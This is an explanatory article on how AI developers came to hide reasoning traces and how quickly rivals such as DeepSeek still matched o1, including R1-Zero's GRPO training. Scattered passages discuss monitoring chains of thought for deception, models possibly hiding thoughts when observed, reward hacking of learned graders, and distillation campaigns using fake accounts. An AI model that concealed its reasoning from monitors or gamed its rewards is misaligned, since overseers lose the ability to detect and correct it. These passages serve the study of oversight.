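# How far hiding reasoning traces slowed the spread of reasoning models

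## What a reasoning trace is and why developers began to hide it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. The full text of that reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI drew wide attention to such models when it released o1 on 12 September 2024, but it hid o1's traces. ChatGPT users instead saw a short paraphrase of the trace, called a reasoning summary, before the answer. OpenAI hid the traces partly to protect its lead, because a competitor that can read a model's traces can train its own model on them. Google and Anthropic showed their models' traces for a time, but both had switched to summaries by the end of May 2025. Other developers still built comparable models within months of o1's release, so it is unclear how much hiding the traces delayed them.

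### How a reasoning model works

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately and has to work it out while writing it. A reasoning model first writes scratch work in a separate stretch of text. There, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who use its Claude models, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. It then draws on all of this text to write the answer.

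Users had been getting some of this effect since 2022 by adding "Let's think step by step" to their questions, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. OpenAI went further and trained o1 to reason step by step, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports the gain on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier flagship, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

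An invented problem shows what a user can and cannot see. A shop sells pens only in packs of 4 or 7. What is the largest number of pens that a customer cannot buy exactly?

| What the provider shows | Text |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Totals I can make: 4, 7, 8, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16. 13 fails, because 13 − 7 = 6 and neither 13 nor 6 divides by 4. After that 14, 15 and 16 all work, so maybe 13 is the answer. Check 17 first. 17 − 7 = 10, 17 − 14 = 3, and none of 17, 10 or 3 divides by 4. So 17 fails too, and 13 was wrong. 18 = 14 + 4. 19 = 7 + 12. 20 = 5 × 4. 21 = 3 × 7. That is four in a row, and adding packs of 4 to those reaches every larger number. So 17. |
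| Summary | I worked out which totals the two pack sizes can make and looked for the point after which every total is possible. |
| Bare answer | 17 |

Real traces are usually much longer. OpenAI tells developers to expect a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

### Why a trace is worth copying

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *RL backlog*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, notes that developers usually do this by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's text.

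A student model that trains on the bare answer above learns to match this question with the number 17, which doesn't help it with packs of 5 and 9. The summary adds the general idea but leaves out the arithmetic and the mistake. The trace includes the premature guess of 13, the check that ruled it out and the reason for stopping at four totals in a row, and those habits carry over to other problems. The trace is also longer, so it gives the student more to imitate. It can be useful for training even if it doesn't accurately record how the original model reached its answer, as long as writing in the same way helps the student get more answers right.

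Developers also value traces for their own use. In a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted that January, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor. When o1 reaches the right answer after several dead ends, its developer can cut the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. If that is right, a developer that publishes its traces gives competitors some of the data it would use to train its own next model.

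### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's traces

OpenAI's launch post for o1 has a short passage headed "Hiding the Chains of Thought". It names three considerations: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace. Nearly all of the passage is about monitoring. OpenAI argues that if a trace is legible and reflects what the model is doing, the company can read it for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. That works only while the model can write anything in the trace, because training that rewarded acceptable-looking traces could remove the evidence of bad behaviour and leave the behaviour in place. So OpenAI would not train o1's traces to comply with its policies or to please users. But a trace without that training may contain things OpenAI does not want to show the public, so it hides the traces from users.

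OpenAI did carry out monitoring of this kind, which shows that the safety reason was more than a pretext. In the system card for o1, a safety report released with the full model on 5 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) describes using GPT-4o to check about 100,000 of o1-preview's traces and answers for signs of deception. The monitor flagged 0.17% of them, but this figure is only a rough guide because the monitor had been 92% accurate on a small test set.

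That is a better reason for leaving traces untrained than for hiding them. A provider can leave a trace untrained and still show it with a warning, roughly as Anthropic did five months later. User experience does not require secrecy either, since an interface can collapse a long trace behind a button. Competitive advantage, which OpenAI mentioned in just two words, is the only one of the three considerations that requires withholding the trace.

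On the day of the launch, Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took those two words to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other models from training on reasoning work it had paid for. He was "not at all happy" with the decision. Developers who used o1 through its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, paid the same rate for the reasoning tokens as for the answer but could not see them. He wrote that this was a big step backwards for someone who builds on language models and needs to know why a prompt went wrong.

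OpenAI conceded that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This helped users, but it also meant that, from o1's release, anyone collecting its answers as training material got part of the content of the hidden reasoning.

### Four things a developer can keep secret

The reasoning trace is one of several things a developer of a new kind of model might want to protect. These things differ in how hard they are to keep secret and in what a competitor can do with them.

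- The fact that a method works. A competitor that knows this can stop hedging between research directions and put its people and computers behind one.
- The training recipe: which problems the model practises on, how the developer scores its attempts, which algorithm turns the scores into changes in the model, and how much computing power all this takes.
- The traces, which a competitor can use to train a student without knowing the recipe.
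- The weights, meaning the numbers inside the model that training has set. Whoever has these has the model, and can run it to produce as many traces as they like.

OpenAI disclosed the first of these in full. In the launch post, it said that o1 learned through large-scale reinforcement learning on its own chain of thought, and that this taught the model to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when one is not working. Two charts show o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking per question. These may have been the most useful part of the announcement for another laboratory, since they show that the approach works and keeps improving results as more computation is used. OpenAI would have found it hard to sell the model without revealing something of the sort.

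OpenAI kept its training recipe secret. The launch post calls the algorithm "highly data-efficient" but does not describe it. The training section of the system card is about as vague. It lists public datasets, paywalled and specialised material from partners, and datasets built in-house, but does not explain how OpenAI scored the model's attempts.

OpenAI also withheld the traces, apart from a few examples. It published o1-preview's chain of thought on several difficult problems in the launch post, and some abridged passages in the system card. These are enough to show researchers what a successful trace looks like, including its backtracking and checks, but far too few to train a student model on. The weights never left OpenAI, and people could use o1-preview only through ChatGPT or the API. Willison noted that the API was at first open only to customers who had already spent $1,000.

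Hiding traces therefore blocks one of several ways that reasoning models can spread. It does not stop a competitor who learns from the announcement that the method works and tries to reproduce it independently.

### Who showed traces and who hid them

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the first large break with OpenAI's practice in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 and let every user read the whole trace. According to Asimov's Addendum, the feature was hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers to open up. R1 was also open-weight, meaning that anybody can download and run it. People who run such a model on their own machines can read every token it produces, so a developer can hardly hide the traces without also keeping the weights private.

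OpenAI responded in February 2025 by showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning. Until then, o1, o1-mini and the newer o3-mini had shown only summaries, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quotes the company's explanation that the model reviewed the raw trace, removed anything unsafe, simplified complicated ideas and could translate the result into the user's language. The new display was still a summary, though a longer one, and some users complained that it wasn't the raw trace.

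Anthropic went further on 24 February 2025, when it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking visible "in raw form". *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons: users could check answers more easily, researchers could look for contradictions between what the model thought and what it told people, and the traces were interesting to read. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had left the traces out of some of its usual training, in this case the training that gives Claude its character, and it simply warned readers that they would find half-baked and misleading thoughts there. In rare cases, it encrypted passages that might do serious harm.

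The same post lists drawbacks of showing traces. Traces might help people get around the model's safeguards. More speculatively, a model that learned its thoughts were on display might begin to hide some of them. Anthropic also reported that models very often act on factors they never mention in their thinking, which weakens the case for both monitoring and displaying it. The post does not list competitors' use of the traces as a drawback. Anthropic called the feature a research preview and said it would reconsider it for later models.

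For about three months, anyone could read raw traces from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. Google's were available in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its Gemini models. In May 2025, around the time of its annual developer conference, Google replaced them with summaries. Developers protested in a thread titled *Massive Regression* on Google's forum, and a Google product lead replied there. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* identifies the product lead as Logan Kilpatrick.

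Kilpatrick replied that Google had already removed raw thoughts from its API some months earlier, but had left them in AI Studio because developers needed them. By his account, the new summaries were a gain for API users, who had been getting nothing. He added that very few people read the thoughts in the consumer app, and that Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He did not mention competitors. His reply explains fairly well why Google simplified a consumer app, but much less well why it took raw traces away from developers after acknowledging that they needed them.

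When Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, it began using a smaller model to condense long traces. Anthropic said this was necessary only about 5% of the time, since most traces were short enough to display in full. It also said that customers who needed the raw text could ask its sales team. The 5% probably mattered disproportionately, because the longest traces tend to come from the hardest problems.

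Anthropic explained the change differently in different places. It told the press that the change would preserve visibility "while better securing our models", as Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) reports. In its developer documentation, which Willison quoted that day, it cited "preventing misuse". It was more direct in a draft of the announcement, where it said the change was partly to protect its "competitive advantages", according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic's new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps*. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued to return its full thinking, and Anthropic still documented this in October 2025.

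### The practice in late 2026

All three companies now withhold raw traces from ordinary customers, and on their recent models developers must request even a summary. OpenAI leaves summaries out of API responses unless the developer requests them, and for its latest models the developer's organisation may first have to verify its identity. Google lets developers switch on summaries of Gemini's thinking, which it describes as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Anyone who runs DeepSeek's R1 or another open-weight reasoning model can still read its full traces.

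Anthropic has moved furthest from its original practice. According to its current documentation, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Since Claude Opus 4.7, the default has been to return no thinking text, though customers still pay for every reasoning token. Willison (2026) released software support for that model in *llm-anthropic 0.25* on 16 April 2026. On several recent models, requests to write out the model's internal reasoning in the answer may be refused, and the API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction".

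Both OpenAI and Anthropic send the full reasoning to API customers in encrypted form. The customer cannot read it but returns it with the next message so that the model can continue from where it left off. Both companies have added further protections. OpenAI discards the encrypted reasoning in some circumstances, such as when it turns up under a different organisation's account, and calls this one of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic introduced stricter checks for accounts opened from 31 August 2026, and applied them to every account for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* attributes the checks to illicit distillation campaigns, some using thousands of fake accounts, that set out to extract the abilities of advanced models, "especially thinking". It says the resulting models can acquire those abilities without the safeguards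 against misuse.

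## How long rivals took to match the first reasoning models

OpenAI launched o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The first prominent rival appeared 69 days later. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, which equalled the full o1 on several well-known tests, followed 130 days after o1-preview. By the end of February 2025, Alibaba, Google, Moonshot AI, xAI and Anthropic had released reasoning models too. The lag, meaning the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level, also depends on which event it is measured from and what counts as the same level.

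### The first followers

The developers' announcements repeatedly report scores on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and a rating on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site. The percentages below are the developers' own figures for the share of questions a model gets right with one attempt at each.

| Model | Developer | Released | Days after o1-preview | Weights | Traces | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces |
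|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 0 | Closed | Hidden | 44.6% | 73.3% | 1,258 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 Nov 2024 | 69 | Closed | Shown | 52.5% | Below o1-preview | 1,450 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 27 Nov 2024 | 76 | Open | Shown | 50.0% | 65.2% | – |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 Dec 2024 | 84 | Closed | Hidden | 79.2% | 75.7% | 2,061 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 Dec 2024 | 98 | Closed | Shown | 35.5% | 58.6% | – |
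| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | Open | Shown | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | Closed | Shown | 77.5% | – | 94th percentile |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, updated | Google | 21 Jan 2025 | 131 | Closed | Shown | 73.3% | 74.2% | – |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 Feb 2025 | 158 | Closed | Partly hidden | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 165 | Closed | Shown | 61.3% | 78.2% | – |

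The o1 scores are for the version OpenAI offered developers on 17 December. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took them from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to use from mainland China. Grok 3 has no scores here because xAI's headline results scored the most common of 64 answers. xAI obscured part of Grok 3's thinking in its app, and Elon Musk said this was to prevent distillation.

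DeepSeek's November preview gave users 50 messages a day through a website, and DeepSeek had not yet published a model card or an account of the training, according to Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI With New Reasoning Model*. The model beat o1-preview on AIME but trailed it on GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench and ZebraLogic's logic puzzles. More tellingly, its AIME accuracy rose from 21% when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7% when it used more than 100,000, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek had thus reproduced one of the two trends in OpenAI's launch charts within ten weeks of that launch.

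Alibaba's QwQ came a week later, and anyone could download it. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it "clearly inspired by" o1. The Decoder reports that it tended to switch languages mid-answer and get stuck in loops, and that it had trouble with tasks that need common sense.

SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model* (2024) dates Google's first attempt to 19 December. The model scored lower than o1-preview on both AIME and GPQA Diamond, but an update 33 days later roughly doubled its AIME score. DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Thinks Faster* puts the new version ahead of R1 on GPQA Diamond and slightly behind o1 on both tests. In a post that The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* reproduces, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, traced the model's planning methods back to AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program of the 2010s, so Google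 had relevant experience that did not come from o1.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi k1.5 at almost the same time as R1. In its technical report, the company said the model matched or outperformed both o1 and R1, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025). Two Chinese companies therefore reached similar mathematics scores without relying on each other's finished models, so R1 was unlikely to be a fluke.

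The Codeforces column is the least reliable because each developer estimates the ratings by simulating contests in its own way. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem and gave o1-preview a rating of 1,258, whereas DeepSeek's November comparison listed the same model at 1,428. This 170-point difference is nearly as large as the 192-point lead that DeepSeek's preview appears to have in the table.

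### Which date to count from

R1's release is the natural end point for a first estimate, because R1 had open weights and its developer compared it directly with o1. There are at least four possible starting points.

| Starting event | Date | Days until R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters reports on OpenAI's Q* project | 22 November 2023 | 425 |
| OpenAI launches o1-preview and publishes o1's scores | 12 September 2024 | 130 |
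| OpenAI releases the full o1 in ChatGPT | 5 December 2024 | 46 |
| OpenAI offers o1 to developers through its API | 17 December 2024 | 34 |

The 46-day figure understates how long DeepSeek took to match o1. OpenAI's launch post of 12 September gave results for the full o1, including 74.4% on AIME and 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, although customers could use only o1-preview at the time. OpenAI therefore had a model at roughly that level in September, and R1 reached o1's reported AIME score 130 days later. The 84-day difference between the two figures comes from when OpenAI chose to release the full o1.

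For judging the effect of hidden traces, 130 days is the better number because it counts from 12 September, when OpenAI released the first public model whose traces a competitor could have wanted to read. OpenAI withheld those traces from that day.

The 130 days do not measure how long DeepSeek needed to react, however. DeepSeek had described the learning algorithm it used for R1 in a paper of February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. It also needed a strong ordinary model to start from, and the one it used for R1, DeepSeek-V3, came out on 26 December 2024, only 25 days before R1. The November preview had fewer parameters and a different base, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, another DeepLearning.AI article. DeepSeek may plausibly have had a working method by November and spent part of the remaining time waiting for a better model to apply it to. If so, some of the 130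 days had nothing to do with what OpenAI kept secret about reasoning.

The earliest starting date is November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*. Some staff considered it a possible breakthrough, and it could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of primary-school pupils. Although the story was reported worldwide, no competitor released a model comparable to o1-preview in the 295 days before OpenAI released it. The first comparable model appeared 69 days after that release.

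This contrast suggests that secrecy slowed competitors more before the launch than after it. They had only a rumour to go on until September 2024, when OpenAI released a working product and confirmed the general method behind it, though it kept the traces hidden.

The 295 days reflect more than secrecy, though. OpenAI spent them turning research into a product, and a competitor who had known everything in November 2023 would also have needed time. Competitors' base models were weaker then, too. DeepSeek's flagship at the end of 2023 had 67 billion parameters, while V3 has 671 billion. The record supports the narrower conclusion that no visible race followed press reports of a possible breakthrough, but one did follow a public demonstration.

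OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out. DeepSeek had therefore matched the model OpenAI was selling but not the best one it had built.

### Equal scores and equal ability

On AIME 2024, a 15-question exam, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of about a tenth of a question. The two models were also close on Codeforces and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where R1 solved 49.2% and o1 48.9%.

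Guo and colleagues report larger gaps on other tests. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, R1 answered 30.1% correctly and o1 47.0%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, scored 38.2%, so most of this gap probably reflects differences in the underlying models' factual knowledge. Reading o1's traces would have done little to close it. R1 also trailed o1 on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, scoring 53.3% to o1's 61.7%. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because those tasks took too long to check. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines, tended to reason longer than necessary on easy questions, and sometimes switched to English or Chinese when a user wrote in another language.

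Ordinary users noticed less of a difference. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, after the site adjusted for the answers' length and formatting. This ranking is some evidence about everyday questions, but voters seldom pose problems hard enough to separate the best models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects results on tests that developers don't choose. It also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The figures below come from its entries for o1-preview and o1, and from its *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*. *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* covers the original R1 and an update that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025.

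| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1, January 2025 | R1, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 134 | 141 | 139 | 141 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exams in the style of AIME) | 31% | 73% | 53% | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50% | 77% | 69% | 76% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | – | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | 42% | 40% | 31% | 41% |
| Aider Polyglot | – | 62% | 57% | 71% |
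| METR time horizon | 20 min | 39 min | 27 min | 31 min |

The last row gives the length of software task that a model completes half the time, as estimated by METR, an independent evaluator. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

In January 2025, R1 was ahead of o1-preview on most of these tests and behind the full o1 on all of them. R1 had tied o1 on AIME 2024, but it scored 20 percentage points lower than o1 on the mock exams, which pose the same kind of problem. One possible cause is that R1's base model had seen some AIME 2024 material, since the exam took place in early 2024 and the model's training data ran to July. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledged in its paper that this filter misses paraphrases. The evidence does not establish that such leakage happened, and R1 may have been weaker on problems that differed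 from its training set.

Independent testing has its own oddities, and some of its scores are far below the developers' own. Epoch scored o1-preview at 50% on GPQA Diamond, while OpenAI reported 73.3%. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* gives Google's updated model 57%, while Google announced 74.2%. For R1 and o1, the two sets of figures agree to within about three points, so the comparison between those two models is more reliable.

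By the ECI, DeepSeek passed o1-preview within 130 days but did not match o1 until the May update, 162 days after o1 reached developers and 258 days after o1-preview. The best of the other early followers also fell slightly short of o1. In a 2025 Epoch AI dataset, whose scores differ a little from its current ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 139.1 with its largest thinking budget and Grok 3 mini, a smaller reasoning model from xAI, scored 140.0, compared with about 140.7 for the full o1.

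Google was the first competitor to overtake o1 on this scale. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowly took the lead at the end of March 2025, 200 days after o1-preview, though the two models' uncertainty ranges overlapped. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, o1 led for just over three months, the second-longest lead on record after GPT-4's. Since early 2024, the typical leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

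These measures may still make the followers that published their weights look closer than they were. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

### o3 and the mathematical olympiad

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, again with its traces hidden. DeepSeek's updated R1 arrived 42 days later, 159 days after OpenAI first announced o3. By the companies' own figures, the open-weight model had again almost caught up, scoring 91.4% on AIME 2024 and 81.0% on GPQA Diamond, against 91.6% and 83.3% for o3.

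DeepSeek compares less well on the ECI. In Epoch's 2025 dataset, o3 scored 144.2 and the updated R1 scored 139.6, about level with the model OpenAI had released the previous December. Google passed o3 with a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5 June, 50 days after o3's release. Google and DeepSeek had the same public access to o3's summaries and answers, so something else must explain the difference between them, such as computing power, data or staff.

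The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 is a test case where outsiders had even less to copy. This contest for school pupils requires full written proofs, so a program cannot check the work just by comparing a final number. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, for solutions marked by the olympiad's graders. Neither company released its winning model, though both published their models' proofs, and Google began selling a faster but weaker variant on 1 August.

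On 27 November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 with open weights and reported that the model had also solved five of the six problems. This was 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, almost exactly the interval between o1-preview and R1.

The match in timing is partly coincidence, and the two achievements were not identical. OpenAI and Google attempted the problems under the contest's time limits, and OpenAI stressed that its model was general-purpose. DeepSeek built a model specialised for proofs and tested it months after solutions had appeared online. But DeepSeek reached that score without being able to query OpenAI's model, let alone read its traces. Google's near-simultaneous result shows that a second company had already been working towards the same goal independently. The olympiad results suggest that a capable competitor can close a gap of this kind in a few months, even when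 the original developer withholds far more than the reasoning.

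## Rediscovering the method: reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The most direct way to match o1 without its traces was to work out how to train such a model. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, an experimental model released alongside R1. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program marks the model's final answers. R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate during this training, yet it came to write long traces in which it checked and corrected its work. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models, and DeepSeek has not released all the data needed to check this. Even so, the published evidence shows that a laboratory with a strong base model could find the method without reading o1's traces.

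### What researchers had published before o1

By August 2024, researchers had published most of the ideas behind reasoning models. The most relevant ideas come from four lines of work that DeepSeek cites in *DeepSeek-R1*.

- Chain-of-thought prompting. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps.
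- STaR. Also in 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues let a model write its own reasoning for problems with known answers, kept the attempts that ended correctly and fine-tuned the model on them. They then repeated the process with the improved model.
- *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a process reward model, a second model that marks every step of a solution and not just the final answer.
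- Test-time compute. In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that giving a model more computation per question can help more than making the model larger. One of their methods used a process reward model to guide a search through possible solutions.

The literature lacked a convincing result. STaR was close to the method that eventually worked, but Lightman and colleagues favoured marking every step, and other researchers favoured search. Moonshot AI wrote in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), its technical report on the model it launched alongside R1, that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models "has not produced competitive results".

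### What the launch of o1 added

The o1 launch post showed that reinforcement learning on a chain of thought worked, which had been the main doubt. Its charts plot o1's AIME accuracy against computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires multiplying the computing power. A competitor could infer that even if a small trial was disappointing, the method might still work with more computing power.

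Besides the sample traces, competitors could learn from *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview that members of the team gave Sequoia Capital after the launch. Lightman, the lead researcher on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve its models' mathematics, partly by building special-purpose systems. He recalled that a model trained with the new method outscored all of those systems, and that its traces contained remarks such as "Wait, this is wrong." Brown said that Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method in AlphaGo, suited Go but did not work in poker, whereas o1's way of thinking was more general. These remarks suggested that a competitor should train one general model and let it reason in ordinary text.

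OpenAI did not reveal how it rewarded the model, though, and some of its results suggested that it hadn't used the simplest method. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 93% of AIME problems when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts at each. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, a version of o1 wrote many candidate programs, and a selection procedure chose 50 to submit for each problem. That procedure, which also included a learned scoring function, accounted for nearly 60 of the model's 213 points. A reader could reasonably suspect that learned scoring functions or search also played a large part in o1's training.

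### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek used none of these extras. It describes the following procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*.

1. Start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that has learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books but has had no fine-tuning on how to answer questions.
2. Give it a problem, with an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each in a marked section.
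3. Sample 16 separate attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long.
4. Mark them by fixed rules. A maths answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For programming problems, software runs the model's code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, checks that the attempt uses the required sections.
5. Adjust the model so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
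6. Repeat for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems in each.

The rules don't score the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek also avoided using another neural network as the grader, because it had seen models earn high rewards by exploiting a grader's flaws instead of doing the task, a failure known as reward hacking. Without such a grader, it could only use problems with answers a program can check, so it left out mathematical proofs.

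The learning algorithm in the fifth step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published before o1. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the earlier problem about pens in packs of 4 and 7, whose answer is 17. All four attempts use the required format, so the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The accuracy rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

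| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 17 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 | −0.58 |

Training makes all the text of attempt 2 more likely, including any check that prevented the wrong answer, 13. No person or program has to recognise that check as useful. Over thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers appear more often in the rewarded attempts, so the model learns them.

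If three of the four attempts had been right, each correct one would have had an advantage of only +0.58 and the wrong one would have had −1.73, so rare outcomes get more weight. If all four had been right, or all wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve hard problems some of the time.

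To turn advantages into changes in the model, GRPO maximises the following quantity, averaged over the attempts:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so within one round the model gains nothing from making a good attempt more than 1 + ε times as likely, or a bad one less than 1 − ε times as likely. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek set β, the weight of that penalty, to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

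GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less memory and computing power than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm. PPO usually needs a second model of similar size to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a set of maths problems, PPO came close to GRPO once researchers had tuned it carefully, so a competitor who didn't know about GRPO could have used PPO.

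With one attempt per problem, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, far above o1-preview's score and just below o1's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Training on the exam itself is unlikely to explain the score, because DeepSeek drew its maths training problems only from competitions held before 2023. The finished R1 later solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after its release, compared with 80% for o1.

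The traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. Words associated with second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, after which both length and accuracy jumped. Some of the late change may therefore be due to the higher limit, although DeepSeek presents the changes as the model developing on its own.

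The run took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That excludes the base model, which cost far more, but any company that already had such a model could afford to try the method.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese in its traces and was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek used four training stages to make a product.

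The first stage, called the cold start, gave the model a more readable style. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's traces that were legible and reached correct answers. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, rewrote them in a conversational first-person voice, and DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the rewritten traces. The second stage repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language.

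In the third stage, DeepSeek sampled many solutions from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, which gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set. The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For the final 400 steps, DeepSeek added general requests, which neural reward models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. It kept this part short because longer training led to reward hacking. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, using these scores as rewards was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

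The following scores come from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version that Nature published that September. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's answers on general requests.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
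| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After the cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
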